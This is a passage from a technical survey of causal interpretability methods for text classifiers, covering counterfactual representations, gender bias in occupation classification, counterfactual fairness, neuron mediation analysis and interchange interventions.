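They assume that all values of the concept are equally common and that the representations of texts with the same value follow a multivariate normal distribution. The distribution may differ between values, except that x⊥ on its own has the same distribution for all of them. It follows that x∥ is a linear function of x⊥ plus noise:

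x∥ = W(z) × x⊥ + b(z) + s(z) × U_z

Here s(z) is the spread of the noise. Each value z has its own noise term U_z with a mean of zero, and these terms are independent of one another.

For a man's biography, abduction then determines U_man but gives no information about U_woman. The counterfactual x∥ is therefore random, and its mean is W(woman) × x⊥ + b(woman), which is what the regression predicts. Within this model, the counterfactual representation is exactly the mean of Pearl's counterfactual.

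A model with a single noise term for both values gives a different answer. If the regression for men is 0.5x⊥ − 1, it predicts 0 for the biography in the example, so the observed 0.3 is noise. If the same noise applies after the change, with the same spread, the counterfactual x∥ is 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. Both models produce the same representations for men and for women, and the same results if someone sets the gender at random, so no data or experiment can show which is correct. More generally, if the noise terms for men and women have a correlation of r, the mean counterfactual is 2 + 0.3r, which ranges from 1.7 to 2.3.

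Lemberger and Saillenfest considered a single noise term and rejected it because it would fix the position of each counterfactual relative to the original, and they see no justification for this in how people write texts. But assuming independent noise terms is also a strong assumption, because it means that whatever put this biography 0.3 above the line for men would not affect its position among women's biographies. If the rewritten text differs only in a name and a few pronouns, some of that 0.3 would probably remain. Also, using their formula to change the biography from man to woman and back gives (2, 0) instead of the original (2, 0.3).

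Using the mean representation is a further approximation. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) requires the classifier's average output probabilities, which generally differ from its output probabilities for the mean representation. Lemberger and Saillenfest also tried drawing the unknown noise at random, but this did not significantly improve their results.

A common steering method gives the answer of 2.3. When the two regressions have the same slope and spread, sharing the noise amounts to adding the difference between the groups' average vectors to every representation. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that this shift is the smallest affine change to one group's vectors that gives them the other group's average. *MidSteer* treats exchanging concepts as a separate problem and looks for the affine change that least disturbs the rest of the representation.

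Saillenfest (2026) adopts a deterministic counterfactual in *MUtE*, constructing an invertible function for each concept value that turns the vectors with that value into a standard normal distribution. To change a man's biography to a woman's, one applies the function for men and then the inverse of the function for women. If the two groups differ only by a shift, as in the example, the result is again 2.3. Saillenfest acknowledges that infinitely many such functions erase the concept equally well, and chooses among them by favouring shifts along the difference between the group averages. *MUtE* imposes a fixed relation between a text and its counterfactual, which the 2024 paper had called unjustified. Both are legitimate modelling choices, but agreement with Pearl's definition is no reason to prefer either, since each agrees with it under its own causal model.

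### Correlates of the concept

The causal model also assumes that the concept shares no causes with the rest of the text and does not affect x⊥. However, the split relies on covariance, which can come from things other than the concept's effects.

Replacing gender can give misleading results for the biographies from the discussion of erasure, which are pairs (g, p) of gender and profession. The part of the representation that does not covary with gender is proportional to p − 0.6g. For a male surgeon, (1, 1), p − 0.6g is 0.4. His counterfactual representation must keep that value and have g = −1, so it is (−1, −0.2). If a classifier outputs p and ignores gender, changing his gender still appears to lower his score by 1.2.

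This is a general problem. The average x⊥ is the same for every concept value, and a least-squares regression passes through the averages of its data, so the counterfactual representations of all the men's biographies have the same average as the representations of the real women's biographies. The estimated average effect on any score that is a linear function of the representation is therefore exactly the difference between the two groups' average scores, which is the correlational comparison that causal methods are supposed to improve on. In the politician example, it would give 0.50 instead of 0.20. Sharing the noise would not help, because it changes the estimates for individual texts but not their average.

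If nothing confounds the concept and the text, the difference in averages is the correct total effect. In the biography example, this would hold if gender influenced people's choice of profession and the two had no common cause. The 1.2 would still include the effect of the change of profession. Exchanging only the name and pronouns would not change this classifier's output.

### Names and moods

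Lemberger and Saillenfest first tested their method on sentences with known counterfactuals. Their dataset, EEEC+, extends the mood sentences that Feder and colleagues used for *CausaLM*. It has 40,000 short texts covering two genders, three racial groups and five moods. As before, a program creates the counterfactuals by swapping first names and pronouns, for example "Heidi" for "Hugh". In the aggressive version, 80% of joyful texts and 20% of the others have one particular value of the concept, while in the balanced version mood and concept are unrelated. The classifier is a logistic regression on vectors from BERT, with no further training of the encoder.

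For gender, the classifier predicted the same mood from the counterfactual representation as from the real counterfactual in 83% of cases after balanced training and 72% after aggressive training. The next table shows the average effects. The effect on one text is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

| Concept and training data | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
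| Gender, aggressive | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.192 | 0.211 |
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that the estimates for aggressive training are too high because a small share of texts have poor counterfactual representations. They rank the texts by how much the classifier's output on the counterfactual representation differs from its output on the real counterfactual. For gender, the correlation between the estimated and true individual effects is above 0.75 among the best 66% of texts and above 0.5 among the best 91%. This is weak support, because the two effects must be close whenever the two outputs are, so the ranking selects the texts on which the method succeeds. The ranking also requires the real counterfactuals, which a user of the method would not have.

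The gap for balanced training is much larger. The estimate is close to zero, which Lemberger and Saillenfest expect because a classifier trained on balanced data has no gender bias. But rewriting the texts changes its output by 0.159 on average. One likely reason is that the classifier responds to individual names. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" changes many components of the vector, whereas the counterfactual representation differs from the original in only one direction. Some names will raise the probability of joy and others will lower it, but these changes don't cancel out because the average uses absolute values.

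On this reading, 0.013 could be a fair estimate of the classifier's systematic response to gender, but it misses more than 90% of the effect that rewriting has on a typical text's score. Replacing names with others of the same gender would test this. If that also changed the output by about 0.16, the true effect in the table would mostly reflect the choice of name.

### Restaurant reviews

On CEBaB, Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their method with the baseline that matches reviews on predicted labels. The table shows the average errors for a star-rating classifier. The version of their method shown here treats "not mentioned" as a third value of each aspect.

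| Distance | Random guess | Matching | Counterfactual representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Norm difference | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The counterfactual representations were better at estimating the size of the effects but slightly worse at estimating their direction, where neither method was much better than guessing. The advantage on the L2 distance is uncertain because the errors varied considerably between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.14 for matching and 0.10 for counterfactual representations. Matching was also at a disadvantage because it relied on a classifier that predicted the aspect labels with only 68% accuracy.

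The average effects show a clearer weakness. The next table gives the average change in the classifier's rating, in stars, when one aspect changes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | True effect | Counterfactual representation | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Matching was closer for all four aspects. Counterfactual representations overestimated the effect of service by almost half, as one would expect if they also pick up correlated concepts. Diners who complain about the service often dislike the food too, and the method doesn't hold the opinion of the food fixed. Matching is meant to hold it fixed by using a review with the same labels for the other three aspects. But when the change was to "not mentioned", counterfactual representations were closer in six of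 eight cases.

### Gender and occupation

For a practical application, Lemberger and Saillenfest used BiasInBios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) created it for *Bias in Bios*, to study how gender affects occupation classification. They found that the share of people in an occupation who are correctly classified differs between men and women, and that these differences correlate with the occupation's gender imbalance. Some bias remained after they deleted first names and pronouns, because other words act as proxies for gender.

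Lemberger and Saillenfest adapt one of that study's measures to find the occupations that a classifier confuses because of gender. They take the biographies of men in occupation T that the classifier labels correctly after they change the gender to "woman". The misclassification rate for a false occupation F is the share of these biographies that the classifier labels F before the change.

Of the male interior designers whom the classifier labels correctly when their representation is female, it labels 38.46% as architects when their representation is male. The rate for male paralegals mistaken for attorneys is 33.33%. For women, the highest rates are 10.77% for surgeons mistaken for physicians and 10.53% for chiropractors mistaken for physicians. The largest rates may come from very few biographies, since 38.46% equals 5 out of 13 and 33.33% equals 1 out of 3.

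The method recovered eight of the ten pairs of occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues had identified by swapping the gender words in the biographies. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods are quite different, but their numbers don't mean the same thing. Swapping gender words leaves the rest of the biography unchanged, as Lemberger and Saillenfest point out, while a counterfactual representation can also change whatever correlates with gender. If male designers write more about buildings and female designers more about furniture, that difference may be why changing a man's representation to "woman" makes his biography look less like an architect's.

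### Counterfactual fairness and invariance

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use Pearl's framework to define when a classifier treats a person fairly. Let A be a protected attribute such as race, X the person's other observed attributes, and Ŷ_a the prediction they would get under do(A = a). The classifier is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

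for every prediction y and every other possible value a′. The person's actual attributes appear on both sides because abduction uses them to infer the background variables.

A prediction can be unfair even if it ignores the protected attribute. In an example by Kusner and colleagues, an insurer can't observe how aggressively people drive but knows who has a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively. Charging more for red cars therefore penalises that group. Suppose the preference for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. To set fair prices, the insurer has to use race to calculate U as X − A.

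Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. For a text about a person, with gender as the protected attribute, this means using only the parts that the person's gender does not affect. Lemberger and Saillenfest try to find such a part with x⊥, but they acknowledge that it is unrelated to the concept only in a weaker sense.

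Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply a closely related condition to text classifiers. Let X(z) be the text that would have resulted from setting the concept to z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Nobody observes both texts, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences of invariance that researchers can test on ordinary data. They find that these depend on the causal direction between text and label:

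- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, an invariant classifier's output is independent of the concept among texts with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the concept and label are confounded but did not influence which texts entered the dataset, the output is independent of the concept overall.

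To test whether the distinction matters, Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions. In one experiment on clothing reviews, they planted a signal by altering common words such as "the". The first condition was the correct one because the label caused the text. With the penalty for that condition, reversing the signal changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with at least 2.8% for the other penalty, which also reduced accuracy. On real reviews, the wrong penalty could make a classifier more sensitive to changes in the concept.

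A classifier can meet the right condition without being invariant, because changing a name can raise one text's score and lower another's without altering the overall distribution of scores. But violating the condition is evidence against invariance, so the condition can be used to check the counterfactual representations. Lemberger and Saillenfest trained occupation classifiers on three versions of the BiasInBios representations. The gender gap in the table is the average difference between men and women in the share of biographies classified correctly.

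| Training data | Accuracy | Gender gap | Estimated effect of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| Only x⊥ | 79.1% | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| Originals and counterfactual representations | 79.1% | 0.060 | 0.003 |

The estimated effect for the classifier trained on x⊥ must be zero because the method never changes x⊥, yet most of the gender gap remains. A person's occupation shapes their biography, so the first condition applies, and an invariant classifier should have no gap. Chance could explain part of the gap, especially in small occupations. The condition also assumes that, among people in the same occupation, the parts of the text that gender does not affect are unrelated to gender, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a common cause can violate this assumption. Unless factors like these explain the whole gap, the classifier still responds to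 aspects of gender that the counterfactual representations leave unchanged. An estimated effect of zero is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is fair.

### Turning representations back into text

Finding the text that a counterfactual representation corresponds to can show what has changed. For single words, Lemberger and Saillenfest searched a vocabulary of 150,000 words for the one closest to the new vector. Changing the gender turned "king" into "queen" and "bridesmaids" into "groomsmen". It also turned "maids" into "laborers" and "feminist" into "marxist", so the change evidently affects associations with gender as well as gender itself.

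In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) encode a whole biography, edit its vector and convert the result back into text with two language models. The first model guesses the text from the edited vector, and the second repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing its encoding with that vector. They tried three edits: erasure with LEACE, MiMiC, which gives one group's vectors the average and covariance of the other's, and a stronger version of MiMiC that pushes the vectors further in the same direction.

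MiMiC usually changed the gender that readers perceived. After the edit, annotators identified the person as a man in 82% of the biographies of women, up from 3%, and as a woman in 86% of the biographies of men, up from 10%. Erasing gender with LEACE did not make the texts neutral. When Avitan and colleagues applied it to women's biographies, the share that annotators perceived as male rose from 11% to 66%. Apparently, the decoder often produced masculine words when the vector did not indicate a gender.

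The edits changed more than names and pronouns. Words such as "developer" and "managers" became more common when women's biographies were changed to men's, and "Dr." often became "Ms" when men's were changed to women's. The stronger version of MiMiC turned a male lawyer with a general practice into a woman specialising in family law, including child custody. Avitan and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents gender partly through such stereotypes. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that matching another group's average brings along every difference between the groups, whether or not the encoder treats it as part of gender.

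The conversion itself can alter numbers and places even when nobody has edited the vector, so Avitan and colleagues compare the edited biographies with unedited ones that have gone through the same conversion. The conversion loses considerable information. An occupation classifier trained on converted but unedited biographies had an accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 86.4% for the originals. The edited texts were still useful as additional training data. Adding those from the stronger version of MiMiC to the originals reduced the gender gap from 14.3 to 10.6 percentage points, with an accuracy of 85.8%. Simply deleting gender words reduced the gap to 11.2 points.

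Saillenfest used the same kind of conversion to compare three edits on 628 short biographies. The reference texts are the originals with only the gender words swapped. The table shows how many gender words in the converted texts match the target gender and how much the texts overlap with the reference on the BLEU scale, where 100 means identical. The first row shows the scores for reference texts that were encoded and converted back.

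| Source of the vector | Words with the target gender | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 98% | 79 |
| Shift by the difference of averages | 46% | 61 |
| Matching the average and covariance | 65% | 60 |
| MUtE | 85% | 33 |

MUtE changes the gender most reliably but produces the texts least like the reference. Saillenfest attributes the higher overlap of the other two edits to their tendency to leave the text almost unchanged. This is partly right, since a copy of the original would already overlap strongly with the reference. But the first row shows that a vector can change nearly all the gender words and still give an overlap of 79, so MUtE's low overlap must come mostly from changes unrelated to gender words. In one of Saillenfest's examples, a mathematician with a PhD from the University of South Carolina becomes a woman with a PhD from "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

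## Interventions on the network's internal parts

A trained classifier is a structural causal model whose variables are the network's units, or neurons. An equation computes each unit's value from the units in the layer below. Researchers know all the equations and can set any unit to any value. They can also run the same text with and without an intervention, which is like seeing one patient both with and without a drug. Because they can measure the effects of interventions directly, they don't need the do-calculus to infer them from observational data. It is harder to find out what a unit means, because training does not attach concepts to units.

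Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, used this view early on to explain a network's outputs. They treat each layer as a set of equations and let exogenous variables determine the inputs. Substituting the equations into one another removes the hidden units and leaves a smaller model of inputs and outputs. The average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to α is

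ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

where the baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over the whole range of α. The inputs may share a hidden cause, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that they do not affect one another, so setting one input does not change the distribution of the others. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement in Shapley values in the same way. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) drops this assumption and adds the effects that one input has through another.

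Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent network that classified long sequences of numbers, in which only the first three numbers determined the class. The method gave the third number an effect of zero, even though it helped determine the correct class. To check this result, they replaced each of the three numbers with random noise in a million sequences. This changed 1,956 predictions for the first number, nine for the second and none for the third. The network had learned to classify the sequences without using the third number, so the method had described the network correctly.

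### Neurons as mediators

A causal model that leaves out the hidden units can't show how the network reaches its output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) keeps the hidden units and treats each neuron as a mediator between the text and the output. The paper studies gender bias in language models such as GPT-2, which predict the next word. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability to "she" than to "he". The outcome y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which is 0.14 here. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises y to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

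For a neuron z, the natural direct and indirect effects are

NDE = E[y(man, z from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1]

NIE = E[y(nurse, z from "man") / y(nurse) − 1]

For the direct effect, the network's input is the sentence about the man, but the neuron is held at its value from the sentence about the nurse. For the indirect effect, the input is the sentence about the nurse, and only the neuron is set to its value from the sentence about the man. Both effects are averaged over 2,873 sentences with different professions. For professions such as doctor, the replacement is "woman".

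In the small version of GPT-2, copying about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as copying all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the first two layers. On a different set of sentences, 10 of the 144 attention heads (the components that pass information between words) had as much effect as all 144. The average total effect was 112 in the trained network and 0.12 in one with random weights.

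These effects measure more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but it should still prefer "he" after "The man said that". If the ratio for "man" stayed at 13.1, the total effect would still be about 12. The neurons that Vig and colleagues found therefore carry information about the person's gender, whether it comes from a stereotype or from the word's meaning.

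Vig and colleagues also conclude that neurons amplify each other, because the separate indirect effects of all the neurons in the small GPT-2 add up to only 4, compared with 112 when all of them change together. But a proportional measure produces such a gap even if the neurons work independently. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, each has an effect of 0.6, so their separate effects add up to 6, while their joint effect is 109. Vig and colleagues do report that their results hold for other measures.

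The method also works for classifiers because the outcome can be any function of a network's predictions. For a classifier that scores CVs, a researcher can change the name and pronouns in a CV, run the classifier on both versions, and copy one neuron's activation at a time from one run to the other. The outcome is then the score, and the researcher measures each effect as a difference instead of a ratio.

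Testing neurons one at a time can miss an effect. Suppose two neurons are active for a CV with a man's name but not for the same CV with a woman's name, and either one is enough to raise the score by 0.3. Switching off one neuron in the man's CV leaves the score unchanged because the other is still active, so each neuron has an indirect effect of zero when the name changes from a man's to a woman's. For the reverse change, each has an indirect effect of 0.3, because switching on either neuron in the woman's CV raises the score by the full amount.

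### Swapping values between two texts

An indirect effect measures how much a neuron matters but not what information it carries. To find that out, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compare the network with a simpler causal model whose variables have a clear meaning. The comparison has four steps:

1. Write down a causal model that solves the task through intermediate variables.
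2. Choose a place in the network that may store one of these variables.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. Copy the vector at the chosen place from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

An interchange intervention copies an internal value from the network's run on one input, the source, into the same place in its run on another, the base. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesized causal model adds the first two and then the third. The base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. If the chosen place stores the sum of the first two numbers, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 after the swap. If the network's outputs match the causal model's for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. It correctly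 predicts the results of these interventions while leaving out most of the network's detail.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Their causal model compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. One intermediate variable is the relation between the two object phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread".

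| | Premise | Hypothesis | Premise's object phrase is | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Some baker eats some stale bread | Some baker eats some bread | narrower | entailment |
| Source | Some professor sells every book | Some professor sells every old book | broader | entailment |

The swap changes the base's relation to "broader" and keeps everything else. The causal model then treats the base like the pair "some baker eats some bread" and "some baker eats some stale bread". The bread may or may not be stale, so the label becomes "neutral". Both original labels were "entailment", so a network that outputs "neutral" after the swap must have combined the relation from the source with the words "some baker eats some" from the base, rather than copying the source's answer.

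The dataset, MQNLI, consists of sentences generated from templates, with labels that follow from logic. On its hardest version, a BERT-based classifier labelled 88.5% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 80.2% for a network built around the structure of the sentences and 46.3% for an older kind of recurrent network.

Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentence pairs that the network labelled correctly. They made all one million swaps among them and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the right answer. For almost all the intermediate variables, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the recurrent network. For example, the vector that best matched the relation between the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the premise's adjective. Probes could detect the same relation almost everywhere in the network,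 but only a few places passed the interchange test.

This is good evidence that BERT partly follows the logical procedure, but it was trained on the correct relation for each pair of matching phrases as well as the final labels. Without these extra examples, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The criterion for a group is also fairly weak. A group needs only one swap that should change the label, so a large group may consist mainly of swaps that should have no effect.

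Later studies usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree. In notation similar to that of *PLOT* (2026), a swap counts as a success if

N(b; do(L ← L(s))) = C(b; do(Z ← Z(s)))

where N is the network, C the causal model, b the base, s the source, L the place in the network and Z the intermediate variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same swaps to train a network to follow a given causal model, an idea that one version of the causal proxy models applies to restaurant reviews.

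### Variables spread over many neurons

A network may store a variable in a combination of neurons that it also uses for other purposes. Distributed alignment search looks for such a variable by learning new axes for the representation, without changing the network's weights. It chooses the axes so that swapping values along some of them between inputs makes the network's outputs match the causal model's as closely as possible.

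Suppose two neurons store a concept in their sum and something else in their difference. The base vector is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source vector is (0, 2), with a sum of 2. Copying only the sum from the source into the base gives (2, 0), which has the source's sum and the base's difference. Copying either neuron instead would change both the sum and the difference.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to decide whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. No set of individual neurons in the network corresponded to the intermediate variable "the first two objects are the same", but rotating the axes of a hidden layer was enough to find it.

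### Vectors that no text produces

The vector (2, 0) in the last example came from neither text, and perhaps no text would produce it. If so, the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network treats real texts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can create such a vector. Suppose the representations of one class fill a disc with radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0), at the right edge, with the second coordinate of (0, 1), at the top, gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

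They also construct a small classifier in which such a vector gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Three hidden units each output zero or a positive number, and the classifier chooses class A if their sum is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two real vectors. To turn a class B vector into a class A vector, a researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, as in a common steering method.

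| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The classifier assigns both altered vectors to class A, but it does so for the first only because that vector activates unit 3, which no real vector activates. The labels alone therefore make the intervention seem to work.

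Grant and colleagues found that three widely used kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search, shift the representations of real networks away from their natural distribution. They do not conclude that the results are wrong. A shift is harmless to many claims if it does not affect what the later layers compute, and whether it does harm depends on what the researcher wants to show. For example, a shift may invalidate a claim about how the network chooses a class without invalidating a claim about which class it chooses.

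One way to avoid arbitrary values is to copy only values that the network produced for a real input, as the original interchange interventions do. However, the copied value may still be combined with values that never otherwise occur with it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also distinguishes a full causal abstraction from one that holds only for values that arise in the network itself, and interchange tests support only the second.

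As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues propose learning the axes with a penalty on altered vectors that are far from the average of the real vectors with the same values of the variables. In an artificial task with ten classes, the penalty reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. The researchers warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee a natural mechanism. A vector close to the average can also be unrealistic. In their own small classifier, the average of the two real class A vectors has a sum of zero and so counts as class B.

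*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts an exchange in which one group showed that an intervention can succeed through a normally inactive pathway, and another disputed how often this happens. Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. The paper provides cases where the true mechanism is known, which researchers can use to test methods for detecting misleading interventions.

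### Mappings that fit anything

Distributed alignment search normally uses linear mappings, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens without the restriction. They prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as far as interchange interventions can show, under these conditions:

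- The set of possible inputs is countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different representations.
- Every layer has some representation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

If a layer gives every input a different vector, it contains all the information about the text. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore compute any variable from that layer and rearrange the vectors so that every swap produces the desired output.

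The biography classifier from the discussion of erasure, for example, represents gender and profession as (g, p), where g is 1 for men and −1 for women, and p is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. It outputs p. The product m = g × p is 1 for male surgeons and female nurses, and −1 for female surgeons and male nurses. Since g × m = p, a causal model that calculates profession from g and m gives the same labels as the classifier.

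Suppose a researcher maps (g, p) to (g, m) and copies g from a woman's biography into that of a male surgeon. The surgeon's m is 1, so the altered vector has g = −1 and m = 1. Converting this back to (g, p) gives p = −1, and the classifier outputs "nurse", as the causal model predicts. The classifier and the causal model agree for every pair of biographies, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, and the researcher concludes that the classifier uses gender. But the swap also changed p, because m could not otherwise stay the same.

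Sutter and colleagues show that flexible mappings can also be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, these mappings reached over 80% accuracy for an untrained network with random weights. For a trained network, linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the intermediate variables were easier to find early in the network. This difference disappeared with flexible mappings.

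The simplest reply is to allow only linear mappings, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply in that case. This restriction also resolves the biography example, since m is a product and no linear mapping passes the test for every pair. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear mappings, partly for this reason. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks sometimes store variables nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which mappings are allowed, and that researchers should choose mappings with generalisation and prediction in mind.

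Testing on new inputs rules out some bad mappings. In an experiment where language models had to choose between two names, Sutter and colleagues found mappings that worked perfectly even for networks with random weights. The mappings failed when the test sentences contained new names, apparently because they had memorised the names used in training. However, this check would not catch the mapping in the biography example, which is a simple formula that works for any new biography. A convincing result therefore needs a restricted mapping, a test on new inputs and a comparison with an untrained network.

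The choice of test inputs matters too. In the biographies, gender and profession agree in 80% of cases. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that the classifier uses gender and that p stores it, and copies p between randomly chosen biographies. The output follows the source's profession, which matches the source's gender in 80% of swaps. If the source biographies included equal numbers of surgeons and nurses of each gender, the agreement would fall to 50% and expose the mistake.

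*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies networks that classify images of coloured handwritten digits. The intended causal model uses the digits' shapes, but a network may also use their colours. Ordinary images are not enough to determine which of 64 candidate models a network follows. For one set of networks, the intended model predicted the wrong output for 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables. The paper's method keeps intervening, by editing the images or swapping internal values, until all the remaining candidates predict the same output for every intervention up to a chosen size. These shared predictions are guaranteed to be correct if the network's true causal model is among the 64 candidates. Drawing up such a list is harder for a text classifier, because the concepts it might use are not known in advance.
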